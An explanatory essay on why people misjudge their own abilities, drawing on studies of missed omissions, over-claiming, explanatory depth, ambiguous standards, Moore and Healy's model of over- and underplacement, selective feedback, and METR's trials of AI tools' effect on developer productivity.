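| | Rating of own ability | Rating of own performance |
|---|---|---|
| Words found, before learning what they missed | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Words missed, before learning what they missed | 0.00 | 0.06 |
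| Words found, afterwards | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Words missed, afterwards | −0.29 | −0.23 |

At first, people who had missed many words rated themselves no lower than people who had missed few. Once they learned how many they had missed, they took that number into account in their ratings, although the weight they gave it (−0.23) is only borderline significant by the usual statistical standard. They had not counted their omissions earlier because they didn't know about them. This favours missing information over vanity as the explanation, because a person protecting a flattering opinion could have ignored the list or called the puzzle unfair.

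Jarrett (2005) reports in *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* that Caputo and Dunning tested hundreds of students on tasks such as finding an artist's name hidden in his pictures and spotting grammatical errors in a text. The students rated themselves far more accurately once they knew what they had missed. Caputo and Dunning ended their paper by conceding that they, too, must have left out things they could have done but hadn't thought of.

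In a follow-up, participants bet less money on beating another student at Boggle after learning about their omissions. This wasn't obviously wise, because the other student would probably miss most of the words too, and the participants had learned only about their own omissions. A player who corrected an overestimate of her score this way could end up underestimating her chances against an opponent.

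The study of graduate students is a better test of whether training helps, since anyone can miss words in three minutes. Caputo and Dunning emailed psychology graduate students across the United States and asked them to criticise the methods of four studies containing varying numbers of deliberate flaws. Finding such flaws was part of the students' training, but when they rated themselves they gave no weight to the number they had missed. When the researchers told them about the missed flaws, they lowered their ratings of their methodological skills, except for the skills they used in their own research.

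That exception has two plausible explanations. The students may have had better evidence about their own projects, since supervisors had presumably commented on them. Or they may have been protecting the work that mattered most to them. If they had missed flaws in four strangers' studies, they had some reason to wonder whether they had also missed some in their own.

### Trainees and the people watching them

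A researcher can list every answer to a puzzle, but nobody can do that for most real work. An experienced observer with a checklist comes close, and medical schools employ many such observers.

Barnsley and colleagues (2004) had hospital interns perform seven common procedures while their tutors graded them, using standards that the hospital's experienced doctors and nurses had agreed on. Every intern felt able to teach others how to draw blood from a vein. Only 10% of the tutors agreed, and the tutors judged that nearly half of the interns still needed supervision. 80% of the interns thought they could teach others to insert a catheter into a male patient's bladder, but none of the tutors agreed, and they judged that about half of the interns needed supervision.

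Some of this disagreement may be about what the words mean. An intern who takes "well enough to teach" to mean "well enough to show a first-year" may not be overlooking any mistakes. Watts, Rush and Wright (2009) avoided this problem by comparing particular errors. First-year nursing students were filmed dressing a wound, then watched the recording with an instructor. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors saw more than six.

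The kinds of errors the students missed are more revealing than the number. They caught 92% of the errors that instructors saw in the use of gloves, but only 24% of those in the handling of cleaning solutions and 15% of those in the handling of swabs. Careless or vain students would have overlooked glove errors too. These students seem to have learned that gloves can contaminate a wound but not that swabs can, so they saw nothing wrong when they watched themselves misuse a swab.

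More of the medical students who failed the resuscitation exercise admitted it after watching their videos, but the grades students gave themselves agreed with the examiner's hardly better than chance, both before and after. Vnuk and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from chance, and found 0.03 before the video and 0.002 after. The video may have made the students harsher on themselves in general, without showing the right ones what they had done wrong. A single expert did all the grading, so some of the disagreement may come from that expert's quirks, but even a quirky examiner should agree with accurate students more often than chance.

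### Why a gap doesn't feel like one

The couple with the baby never thought of the blind cord. People often have some other idea in place of the missing one, which makes the gap even harder to notice.

People sometimes don't notice that they lack a fact because they hold a false belief in its place. For example, many people expect a ball that rolls through a coiled tube to keep curving when it comes out, though it will go straight. Dunning describes a survey on welfare by Kuklinski and colleagues (2000) in which the most confident Americans thought that 25% of families received it, when the figure was nearer 7%. People who believed that welfare took 15% of the federal budget were as confident as those who gave the true figure, 1%, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed who was wrong.

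People can also stretch general knowledge to cover a topic they know nothing about. Dunning calls this "reach-around" knowledge. Researchers have caught people using it by asking about things that don't exist, and psychologists call claims to know such things "over-claiming." In a study by Paulhus and colleagues (2003), respondents rated their knowledge of 150 topics, 30 of which the researchers had made up. They claimed at least some knowledge of 44% of the real topics and about 25% of the invented ones.

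A rough calculation shows how much it could inflate a self-assessment. Suppose that people claim real topics they have never met as often as they claim invented ones, and let *k* be the share of real topics they do know something about:

*k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*) = 0.44, so *k* ≈ 0.25

On that assumption, they knew roughly 25% of the real topics and claimed to know another 19% that they didn't, so more than four in ten of their claims would be false. The assumption is crude, since a half-forgotten real name may feel more familiar than an invented one.

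Paulhus saw over-claiming as a way of making oneself look good, and some of it must be, but that motive doesn't explain which invented things people claim to know. Graeff (2003) asked people about consumer brands he had made up, and they claimed to know Yamijitsu stereos and Barjolet cheeses much more readily than Thompson drill bits. Most people have some general impression of Japanese electronics and French cheese, but the name Thompson has no similar association for them to draw on. If respondents only wanted to look well informed, they should have claimed to know the drill bits just as readily.

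Opinion surveys show people doing the same with politics. In one, by Bishop and colleagues (1986), 11% of respondents gave an opinion on a nonexistent "agricultural trade act" when they were offered the option of saying they didn't know what it was. Without that option, around 36% did. People asked about such an act would draw on their real opinions about trade, complaining, for example, that shipments from Japan were killing American products.

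### Explaining how a zip works

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) tested this in an experiment described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. They reported less understanding after writing their explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

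The illusion is larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people. They mention two likely reasons for the difference: people rarely have to explain how things work, and an explanation has no clear end. If you can't name the capital of Mongolia, you know exactly what is missing. But if you explain a zip by saying that the slider pushes the teeth together, you can feel that you have finished, because you don't know how many more steps there are.

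When asked how well they understand something, people may also be answering the easier question of whether they can use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. He wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Similarly, someone may rate his understanding of a zip highly because he can use one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* repeats another suggestion, that people count knowledge they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own.

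Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, give a reason to doubt the usual account of the experiment, which is that explaining a zip shows people the particular steps they don't know. They had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device people had explained and for the others. In later experiments, trying to explain a zip made people report knowing less about how snow forms. Because people often give lower ratings the second time anyway, the researchers added a comparison group who copied out a text instead of explaining something.

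Thinking about zips doesn't reveal a missing fact about snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people generalise from one failure to the rest of what they think they know. If so, people can allow for gaps they haven't found. A drop in someone's rating of their own knowledge is then poor evidence that they have found a particular omission, because they may have become more modest without learning any more about what they missed.

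### When people do admit ignorance

Dunning argues that people can wrongly claim knowledge only when they have enough scraps of relevant information to put together a plausible answer. He uses this to explain why hardly anyone would offer to perform a friend's heart bypass, recite the Icelandic sagas or translate Slovenian proverbs, while many football fans think they could manage the team better than the manager, and some people will rewire a house after watching a neighbour do it once.

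The threshold explanation becomes circular if we decide that the football fan had enough scraps of knowledge because he claimed expertise, and that the would-be surgeon had too few because he didn't. A proper test has to establish who has the scraps before measuring what people claim to know. Graeff's work with brands comes close to this, but teaching people a little about a subject would be a better test. If Dunning is right, a beginner's course should make people claim more knowledge that they don't have.

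In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with made-up finance terms than students in a comparison class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with incentives. The same thing happened in a class on psychology and law, and the students' over-claiming was still elevated two years later.

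Students who choose finance may differ from those who don't, so Atir and Dunning also randomly assigned people to brief training on GPS or on another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training hadn't covered, and their test performance didn't explain the extra confidence. The researchers found that the training had these effects because it made people think of themselves as more expert and gave them a rough framework into which an unfamiliar term could plausibly fit.

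Some learning can make it harder to notice a gap, even as it closes others. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, people who think they know a topic well are more likely to claim to know made-up facts about it. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* passes on the researchers' advice to teachers, which includes giving low-stakes quizzes, having students explain things to one another, and discussing what a course leaves out. Discussing what was left out makes students aware of some gaps they didn't know they had. For example, a student who hears that her course skipped a whole field called derivatives pricing at least knows that she can't do it.

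### Estimating what nobody found

Only someone who knows the full list can tell people what they missed. When nobody knows it, a second person can search independently, and the overlap between the two sets of findings gives a rough estimate of the list's length. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose the couple with the baby search the house separately for hazards. She finds 20, he finds 25, and 10 are on both lists.

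1. He found 25 hazards, and she had found 10 of those, or 40%.
2. If his list is a fair sample of all the hazards in the house, she found about 40% of them all.
3. Her 20 hazards are therefore about 40% of the total, so the total is about 50.

Estimated total = (her number × his number) ÷ number on both lists = (20 × 25) ÷ 10 = 50

She has missed about 30 hazards. Fifteen of these are on his list, and she can deal with them today. The other 15 or so are on neither list. The couple don't know what these are, but comparing the two lists gave them a reason to think they exist, which one list alone could not have done. The estimate is shaky because it depends so much on the overlap. If the lists had shared 8 hazards instead of 10, the estimated total would have been about 63 instead of 50.

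The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning he is as likely to find a hazard she missed as one she found. This assumption usually fails because people notice the same obvious things. Suppose the house has 65 hazards, and 5 of them are so obvious that anyone would find them. Of the other 60, she finds 15 and he finds 20, independently, with 5 in common. Adding the obvious ones gives lists of 20 and 25 with 10 in common, as before. The formula again gives 50, so she concludes that she missed 30 hazards when she actually missed 45. If they split the house between them, the estimate would be too high instead, because their lists would share few hazards even if together they had found nearly all of them.

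Two people with the same training are especially likely to miss the same things. Suppose two nursing students watch a video of a wound dressing that contains 30 errors, 10 each with gloves, swabs and cleaning solutions. If they caught each kind at the rates Watts, Rush and Wright found, each would catch about 13. If they also searched independently within each kind, about 9 errors would be on both lists, nearly all of them glove errors. The formula would put the total at about 19, so each student would think she had missed about 6 when she had missed 17. Each would do better to compare lists with someone who had learned about swabs.

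## Unclear standards, little knowledge of others, and the cues used instead

A nursing student with a complete list of the errors she made while dressing a wound would still not know how well she had done. She would have to decide how much a mishandled swab matters compared with quick, gentle work, and find out whether other students make more errors than she does. She can't settle either question by studying a recording of herself.

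### Everyone's own idea of a good driver

*How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, describes the writer's father, who thought good driving meant caution, and the writer's son, who thinks it means quick reactions and brakes late. Each would call himself the better driver. Suppose an examiner gives the father 9 out of 10 for caution and 4 for reactions, and gives the son 4 and 9. If each man puts 80% of the weight on the quality he values and 20% on the other, he scores himself 8 and the other man 5.

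Father, by his own standard: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8

Son, by his father's standard: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5

By the son's standard, the totals are reversed, so each man rates himself three points ahead. They could agree on all four of the examiner's marks, because they disagree only about how much each mark should count. No fact about their driving would settle that.

Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average, which they say cannot possibly be true. It almost certainly isn't true if all the professors are judged by the same standard. Most people can be above the mean if a few very low performers pull it down, but no more than half can be above the median. However, if one professor is judging their lecturing and another their research, both can be right.

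Inflated ratings should then be most common for traits that people can define in many ways. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg tested this in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989). They had students compare themselves with their peers on traits like "sophisticated", which can describe many kinds of behaviour, and on traits like "punctual", which can describe only a few. The students flattered themselves more on the ambiguous traits, but did so less when the researchers supplied the criteria. Presumably the students given criteria were no less vain than the others, but had less freedom to choose a standard that suited them.

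People's definitions of traits also depend on their opinions of themselves. In the five studies of *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, people who called themselves dominant defined dominance mostly by its desirable side, while people who said they weren't dominant stressed its undesirable side. Definitions also affected self-ratings, since people rated their own dominance differently after researchers drew their attention to good or bad examples of it. When researchers induced people to describe themselves more flatteringly, the participants tended to do so by revising their idea of the trait.

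Vanity clearly contributes to that last result, but people can arrive at a convenient standard without it. The father may have become a cautious driver because he already believed that caution mattered. He then practised it for forty years and became good by his own standard. If everyone works hardest at whatever they think a skill consists of, most people will be better than others by their own definition, even though nobody chose that definition to flatter themselves.

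Clearer standards seem to make self-assessment more accurate. *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (2012), a meta-analysis, found an overall correlation of .33 between people's estimates of their own cognitive ability and their tested ability. Estimates were more accurate when the question named a specific comparison group. They were also more accurate for numerical ability than for general cognitive ability, perhaps because "intelligence" can mean several things, while a sum is either right or wrong.

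*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, a recent paper, reports that people judged their performance at coming up with creative ideas about as accurately as people in earlier studies judged other skills. This is hard to reconcile with the view that unclear standards make self-assessment inaccurate, because creative work has no fixed criteria and no limit on possible solutions, so it should be among the worst cases. The study measured accuracy as a correlation, which would miss general overrating, the error that ambiguity mainly seems to cause. But if each person had used a private definition of creativity, the correlation with an outside score should have been lower too. People may share more of a standard for creative ideas than the lack of written criteria suggests, so we can't assume that people judge a skill badly because it is ill-defined.

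### Above average at cycling, below average at juggling

Juggling has a clear standard, because anyone can count the catches. But a person who knows exactly how many catches she makes may still not know how she ranks, because that depends on how many other people make.

In *Lake Wobegon Be Gone!* (1999), Justin Kruger asked students to compare their skills with those of their peers. On average, they rated themselves above their peers at driving and riding a bicycle, and below them at juggling and programming a computer. Both judgments are mistakes. Being able to ride a bicycle doesn't put someone ahead, since nearly everyone can do it, and a person who can't juggle is about average because hardly anyone can.

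*Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022) repeated Kruger's study and found the same pattern. It also described each skill in an easier or a harder version, and people placed themselves higher relative to others when the version was easier. *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, describes another study, in which students thought on average that they had a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. Ignoring ties, two opponents' chances must add up to 100%, so the average should have been 50%.

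Moore and Small (2007) point out that researchers had used people's belief that they are better than others to explain why so many entrepreneurs start businesses, why chief executives buy other companies, and even why wars break out. If people believe they are worse than others at hard tasks, these explanations can hold only for ventures that look easy to the people who enter them.

Kruger's own explanation was that people start from their own skill when they judge someone else's, and then don't adjust far enough. A student asked how she compares with others at juggling thinks mainly about the fact that she can't juggle. *When good = better than average*, which examines this explanation critically, gives several reasons why people might give others' skill less weight: information about oneself comes to mind more easily, is more vivid, and is often more reliable. The first two would be faults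 in how people use what they know, but the third would not, since it is sensible to rely less on poor information.

### Why everyone feels below average after a hard test

Moore and Healy showed that sensible people with poor information would make the same mistakes. Suppose a class expects to average 50 marks out of 100 on a test, but the test is hard and everyone scores 30. Before seeing any results, each student has only her earlier expectation and her sense of how the test went. We can assume that this sense is right on average, so the test feels to her like a 30.

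She shouldn't take that feeling entirely at face value. Part of it may be mistaken, so her best estimate lies somewhere between 50 and 30:

Estimate = expectation + weight × (how the test seemed to go − expectation)

The weight, between 0 and 1, is how much she lets the experience change her estimate. It might be .75 for her own score, but it should be lower for the other students' scores, say .4, because her experience is evidence about the test they took but not about how they dealt with it.

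1. Her estimate of her own score is 50 + .75 × (30 − 50) = 35, so she overestimates it by 5 marks.
2. Her estimate of the others' average is 50 + .4 × (30 − 50) = 42, so she overestimates theirs by 12.
3. She therefore thinks she is 7 marks below average, when she is exactly average.
4. Every other student reasons the same way, so the whole class believes it is below average.

On an easy test where everyone scores 70, the errors reverse.

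| | Everyone's score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' average | Where she thinks she stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 30 | 35 | 42 | 7 below average |
| Easy test | 70 | 65 | 58 | 7 above average |

The two weights follow from Moore and Healy's assumption that a test can seem to go better or worse than expected for three reasons: its difficulty for everyone, the student's own skill or luck relative to others, and her error in judging how it went. Suppose these account for 40%, 35% and 25% of the variation in her sense of how she did. Her own score depends on both the test's difficulty and her skill or luck, so 75% of that variation is informative about it. The others' scores depend only on the difficulty, so 40% is informative about them. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, 75% and 40% are the weights she should use.

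She has therefore made no error of reasoning. Her estimates were the best she could make with the information she had, though they look biased to a researcher who knows the results. She could do better only by learning something new, such as the class average.

Moore and Healy tested the idea on 82 people, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes: six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, people estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant by giving a probability for every possible score. The experimenters paid them under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest estimates.

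| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column shows overplacement, which is how far ahead of the other person people thought they were, minus how far ahead they actually were. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but placed themselves too low relative to the other person. On easy quizzes, they did the opposite. Across the 18 quizzes, those that produced more overestimation tended to produce less overplacement (a correlation of −.64). A researcher who measured only one of the two could have called the same people overconfident or underconfident, depending on which one they measured.

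The weights also differed as the model predicts. Among people with the same expectations who took equally hard quizzes, each extra right answer raised the estimate of their own score by 0.86 and the estimate of the other person's by only 0.31. Expectations had more effect on the estimate of the other person's score, which rose by 0.28 for each extra point people had expected beforehand, compared with 0.08 for their own.

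The results on the hard quizzes show that people know less about others than about themselves, but they don't show how much of the error comes from prior expectations. When the average score is 0.71 out of 10, people can hardly guess too low, so any uncertainty pushes their estimates up, whatever they expected beforehand. More uncertainty about another person would push estimates of that person's score up further. The easy quizzes have the same problem at the top of the scale, though to a lesser degree.

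A better test is a task decided by chance alone, because people then know as little about how they will do as about how others will do, and have no reason to place themselves higher or lower. According to Moore and Healy, Moore and Cain (2007) found that people expected to beat others at easy tasks and lose to them at hard ones, but expected to do equally well when chance decided the result.

The model can also explain some odd beliefs about risk. Women greatly overestimate their chance of getting breast cancer, yet believe they are at less risk than other women. Smokers do the same with lung cancer. If people's estimates of a small risk start too high, and they know more about their own lives than about other people's, they will lower the estimate for themselves more than the estimate for others. So smokers can believe they are safer than other smokers and still overestimate the danger.

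People were no better at estimating by the eighteenth quiz than at the start, even though they saw their own score, the other person's score and their own rank after each quiz. The model predicts this, because learning that the last quiz was hard doesn't help you judge how hard the next one is for other people.

Moore and Healy's model can't explain all the errors people make when judging how they compare with others. These errors are usually larger when people compare themselves with others directly ("how do you rank?") than when researchers ask for two separate estimates and subtract one from the other. People have the same information in both cases, so the extra error looks like the neglect that Kruger described. Moore and Healy concede this, though they cite research suggesting that the difference disappears when the two questions use matching formats. Neglect can't explain all the errors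 either, because people who give separate estimates have to think about the other person and still misjudge their own place.

### One test under two names

Before each quiz, Moore and Healy's students predicted an average score of 5.36 for themselves and the same for the other person. People usually start with a more personal expectation, such as being good with numbers or hopeless at languages. Psychologists call these settled opinions chronic self-views, and people rely on them when they have little else to go on.

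In *How Chronic Self-Views Influence (and Potentially Mislead) Estimates of Performance* (2003), Joyce Ehrlinger and Dunning gave students the same test under two names. Some students were told it measured abstract reasoning, which they generally thought they were good at, and others that it measured computer programming, which they generally didn't think they were good at. Those who believed they had taken a reasoning test thought they had done better. The questions were identical, so the difference must have come from what the students already believed about their abilities.

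In another of their studies, women rated their scientific ability lower than men did, and then both groups took a ten-question quiz on scientific reasoning.

| | Right answers | Right answers by their own estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Men | 7.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |

The men and women scored nearly the same, but the women rated their performance considerably lower than the men rated theirs. Both groups underestimated themselves, as Moore and Healy would expect on a quiz where people get most questions right. The women's lower opinion of their ability seems to have made them underestimate themselves more.

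It isn't obvious how a self-view affects the estimate. A student might finish the test with no idea how it went and reason that, since she is good at this sort of thing, she probably did well. Or her opinion of her ability might affect her while she is working, making the questions feel easier.

Clayton Critcher and Dunning separated these possibilities in *How Chronic Self-Views Influence (and Mislead) Self-Assessments of Task Performance* (2009) by varying whether people learned what the test was supposed to measure before or after taking it. Someone who estimates her score from her general view of her ability can do so just as well if she learns this afterwards. But the test's label affected people's estimates only when they heard it beforehand. Those who heard it afterwards may already have settled on an estimate, but if so, they must have based it on how the test had felt.

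Ease is often a reasonable cue for telling right answers from wrong ones, because the questions a person answers quickly and smoothly are usually the ones she knows. It fails when something other than knowledge makes the work feel smooth. A wrong rule can do this, as it did for the student who turned over the A and the 7 without hesitation. A person's opinion of her own skill can do it too. *The Upside to Feeling Worse Than Average (WTA)* describes studies in which students who believed they were unskilled at a task also believed they were taking longer and working harder than students who thought themselves skilled, regardless of how well they did.

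Moore and Healy's model assumes that people's sense of how a test went is right on average. If self-views colour that sense, people end up counting the same opinion twice. Take a student who expects 70 on a test and scores 50, and suppose that her confidence makes the test feel halfway between the two, like a 60. With the same weight of .75 as before:

If the test feels like what it was, a 50: 70 + .75 × (50 − 70) = 55

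If the test feels like a 60: 70 + .75 × (60 − 70) = 62.5

She overestimates her score by 12.5 marks instead of 5. She may also feel sure of her estimate, because she believes she has two pieces of evidence for it, her talent and the ease of the questions. But the questions seemed easy partly because she believed she was talented. To a classmate who expected 30 and also scored 50, the test would feel like a 40. That classmate would estimate her score at 37.5, which is 12.5 marks too low.

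### Errors that vanity would not produce

Vanity alone would lead people only to overrate themselves. It would not lead someone to believe that he juggles worse than other people who can't juggle, or that he will lose 94 times in 100 to a student who knows as little about Amazonian plants as he does. When people have vague information about themselves and vaguer information about others, they can err in either direction, depending on whether the task turned out harder or easier than they expected.

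In Moore and Healy's study, the same people placed themselves too high on one trivia quiz and too low on another within about an hour and a half, giving their estimates on a computer, for money. A defender of the vanity account could attribute the low placements to other motives, since Moore and Healy note that people who claim too much status can be ostracised and that expecting to lose spares a person some disappointment. But to explain both results, people's motives would have to change direction with the difficulty of the questions.

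Low opinions of oneself also persist where the evidence doesn't support them. In *Low self-esteem and the formation of global self-performance estimates in emerging adulthood*, people with low self-esteem performed a perceptual task as well as people with high self-esteem, but consistently rated their performance lower. Across all participants, self-ratings did vary with task difficulty, feedback and actual performance. The study compared a group with serious self-esteem problems to a healthy group, so the gap is probably smaller between ordinary people. Still, the pattern looks like that of the classmate who expected 30, who responds to the evidence but starts too low.

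People also find it hard to separate their own ability from the difficulty of a test. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, people who heard they had done badly on a general knowledge test rated their knowledge lower, whether or not the researchers told them how others had done. An easy test raised self-ratings only if the researchers also told people, not always truthfully, that they had done well compared with others. People were right to be cautious about a high score on an easy test, but a low score on a hard test deserved some caution too.

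Vanity is still part of the explanation. Moore and Healy say that their model can't account for the effects of motivation, which they regard as real. It also can't explain why poor performers overrated themselves more when a task seemed personally relevant, as Kim and colleagues found with visual puns. And people who are free to choose a standard often choose a flattering one. But clear definitions and comparison figures would help both modest and vain people, while telling people to be humbler would make the women who took the science quiz less accurate.

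The women's low estimates made them less willing to enter a science competition. Before participants learned their quiz scores, Ehrlinger and Dunning asked whether they would like to enter one, and 71% of the men said yes but only 49% of the women. Women who had done well on the quiz but declined missed a chance to find out how good they were.

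## Why the results of one's actions teach so little

A result is evidence of skill only by comparison with another result, and in everyday life that other result is often missing. This limits what people can learn about their skill from results like those of a science competition, which psychologists call outcome feedback. Such feedback ought to correct a wrong opinion of oneself without anyone having to be frank. A man who wrongly thinks he can cook, for example, will keep making bad food, but he may have nothing to compare it with.

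### The same task without the tool

A programmer who fixes a bug in two hours with an AI tool doesn't know how long it would have taken without the tool. She can't find out by fixing the same bug again, because she would already know the solution.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) supplied the comparison she lacks. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

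| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers believed afterward that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had actually made them take about a fifth longer. Yet they were fairly good at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at .64 with AI and .59 without. They had seen how long thousands of tasks took, but had never seen the same task done both with and without AI.

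The developers could have compared their average times with and without AI, but it would hardly have helped. Each did about 15 tasks. If a developer did eight with AI and seven without, and the standard deviation of his task times equaled their average, the difference between his two averages would have a standard error of √(1/8 + 1/7), or about 52% of the average time. He could not have noticed a slowdown of 19%. Even with all 246 tasks and a correction for difficulty, the researchers could only place the slowdown between 2% and 39%.

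This explains why the developers couldn't know, but not why they guessed in AI's favour. Vanity is an unlikely reason, since experts who weren't judging their own work guessed a bigger time saving. Most people expected AI to help. Some developers also said that working with it took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for taking less time.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because it concerned the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion times by −18% for the original group (with a range from −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the newcomers (−15% to +9%). METR thinks the tools probably speed developers up now, but it calls its data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without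 AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. People who believe in the tool stop working without it, so they can no longer test their belief by comparing how they work with and without it.

That leaves their own estimates, which are high. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. In their answers to at least two questions, seven respondents claimed that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may do different work, but METR leans towards thinking that they remembered the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates.

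### The sixty who were turned away

In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth used the example of hiring to show how people can stay confident in their bad judgment even when they see its results.

1. A manager has 40 jobs and 100 applicants, 70 of whom would do well.
2. She has no insight into people, so her choices amount to a lottery, and 28 of the 40 she hires do well.
3. She concludes that she is right about people 70% of the time.
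4. The other 60 applicants go elsewhere, and she never learns how they would have done.

| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 28 | 12 |
| Rejected | 42 | 18 |

She made 100 decisions and got 46 right (28 good hires and 18 sound rejections). If she had been able to hire everyone, she would have been right 70 times. But she sees outcomes only for the people she hired, the top row of the table, which researchers call selective feedback.

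A manager might choose recruits less well than a lottery would and still see more successes than failures, with 24 good workers and 16 bad ones. A manager can also get better results without better judgment. Suppose 12 of another manager's 40 recruits would have done badly, but she gives every recruit a mentor, and mentoring helps half of those 12 succeed. Then 34 of her 40 hires succeed, and she may well attribute the 85% success rate to her skill at choosing people.

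More experience makes this worse. After ten rounds of hiring, she remembers 280 successes and 120 failures, and in Einhorn and Hogarth's model the run of successes sustains confidence. Evidence can also raise people's confidence when they see no results. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment by Stuart Oskamp (1965) in which people read a case study in stages. The more they read, the more their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

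The manager's record doesn't prove that she lacks insight, either. If only 50 of the 100 applicants were good, choosing 40 at random would have given her about 20 good hires, well below her 28. To find out whether she has insight, she could hire ten of the rejected applicants at random. In the original example, about seven of them would do well, the same share as among her own choices. If only 50 applicants were good, 22 of the 60 she rejected would be good, so about four of the ten would do well. But the test requires her to hire ten people she believes are wrong for the job.

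### Chance, delay and ambiguity

The manager has 40 results to count, but with fewer, luck can hide a real difference in skill. Suppose a woman plays a game against equally experienced opponents and wants to know whether she is slightly better than they are, winning 55% of the time instead of 50%. The standard error of her win rate over *n* games is about √(0.25 ÷ *n*). She would need to play 400 games for a five-point edge to be twice the standard error, which would take nearly eight years at one game a week.

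Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to forecast how they would do against the rest of the field. The poker players' forecasts were random guesses, biased upward. The chess players also overestimated themselves, but their forecasts were informative. Luck matters more in poker, so a player's past results reveal less about how well he plays. However, chess players also know more about their opponents' ability, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to luck.

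Delay makes a result harder to learn from, even when the result is clear. If a surgeon's way of fitting artificial hips causes them to work loose after ten years, and he fits 100 a year, he will have fitted about 1,000 before the first patient comes back. By then he may have changed his technique twice, and he will struggle to remember what he did in that patient's operation.

Results can also be ambiguous even when they arrive quickly. A doctor diagnoses pneumonia in a coughing patient and prescribes antibiotics. A week later the patient is well, but he might have had only a cold and recovered just as fast without the drugs. If he doesn't come back, he may be cured or he may have found another doctor. Vanity will lead a doctor to count all these cases as successes, but even a modest doctor has no better way to tell which ones were.

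### Giving up after a bad start

Selective feedback can also make people underrate themselves. People drop an activity that goes badly at first, so they never see the results that would correct their low opinion. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name recalls Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

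Suppose 100 people take up pottery, and each would make a good pot half the time. Each makes two pots and judges her ability by how they turn out.

- About 25 make two good pots. They think they can't fail, but they carry on, and later pots bring their estimate down to 50%.
- About 50 make one good pot and one bad one. They carry on too, and their estimate stays near 50%.
- About 25 make two bad pots, conclude that they are hopeless and give up.

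Average estimate = 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 0% = 37.5%

Only the beginners who were too optimistic discovered their mistake, because those who were too pessimistic gave up. The bias remains even if people draw more careful conclusions. If the 25 who gave up put their chance of making a good pot at 25% instead of zero, the average estimate is still only about 44%. The bias would be worse in a real pottery class, where people improve with practice and their first two pots are the poorest evidence of how good they could become.

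Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if people merely do less of what they think they are bad at, rather than giving it up altogether. He also shows that most people would underestimate the neglected option even if they revised their beliefs by Bayes's rule. A reluctance to try new things can therefore look like a character trait when it comes from the results people happened to get, as Denrell and March originally argued.

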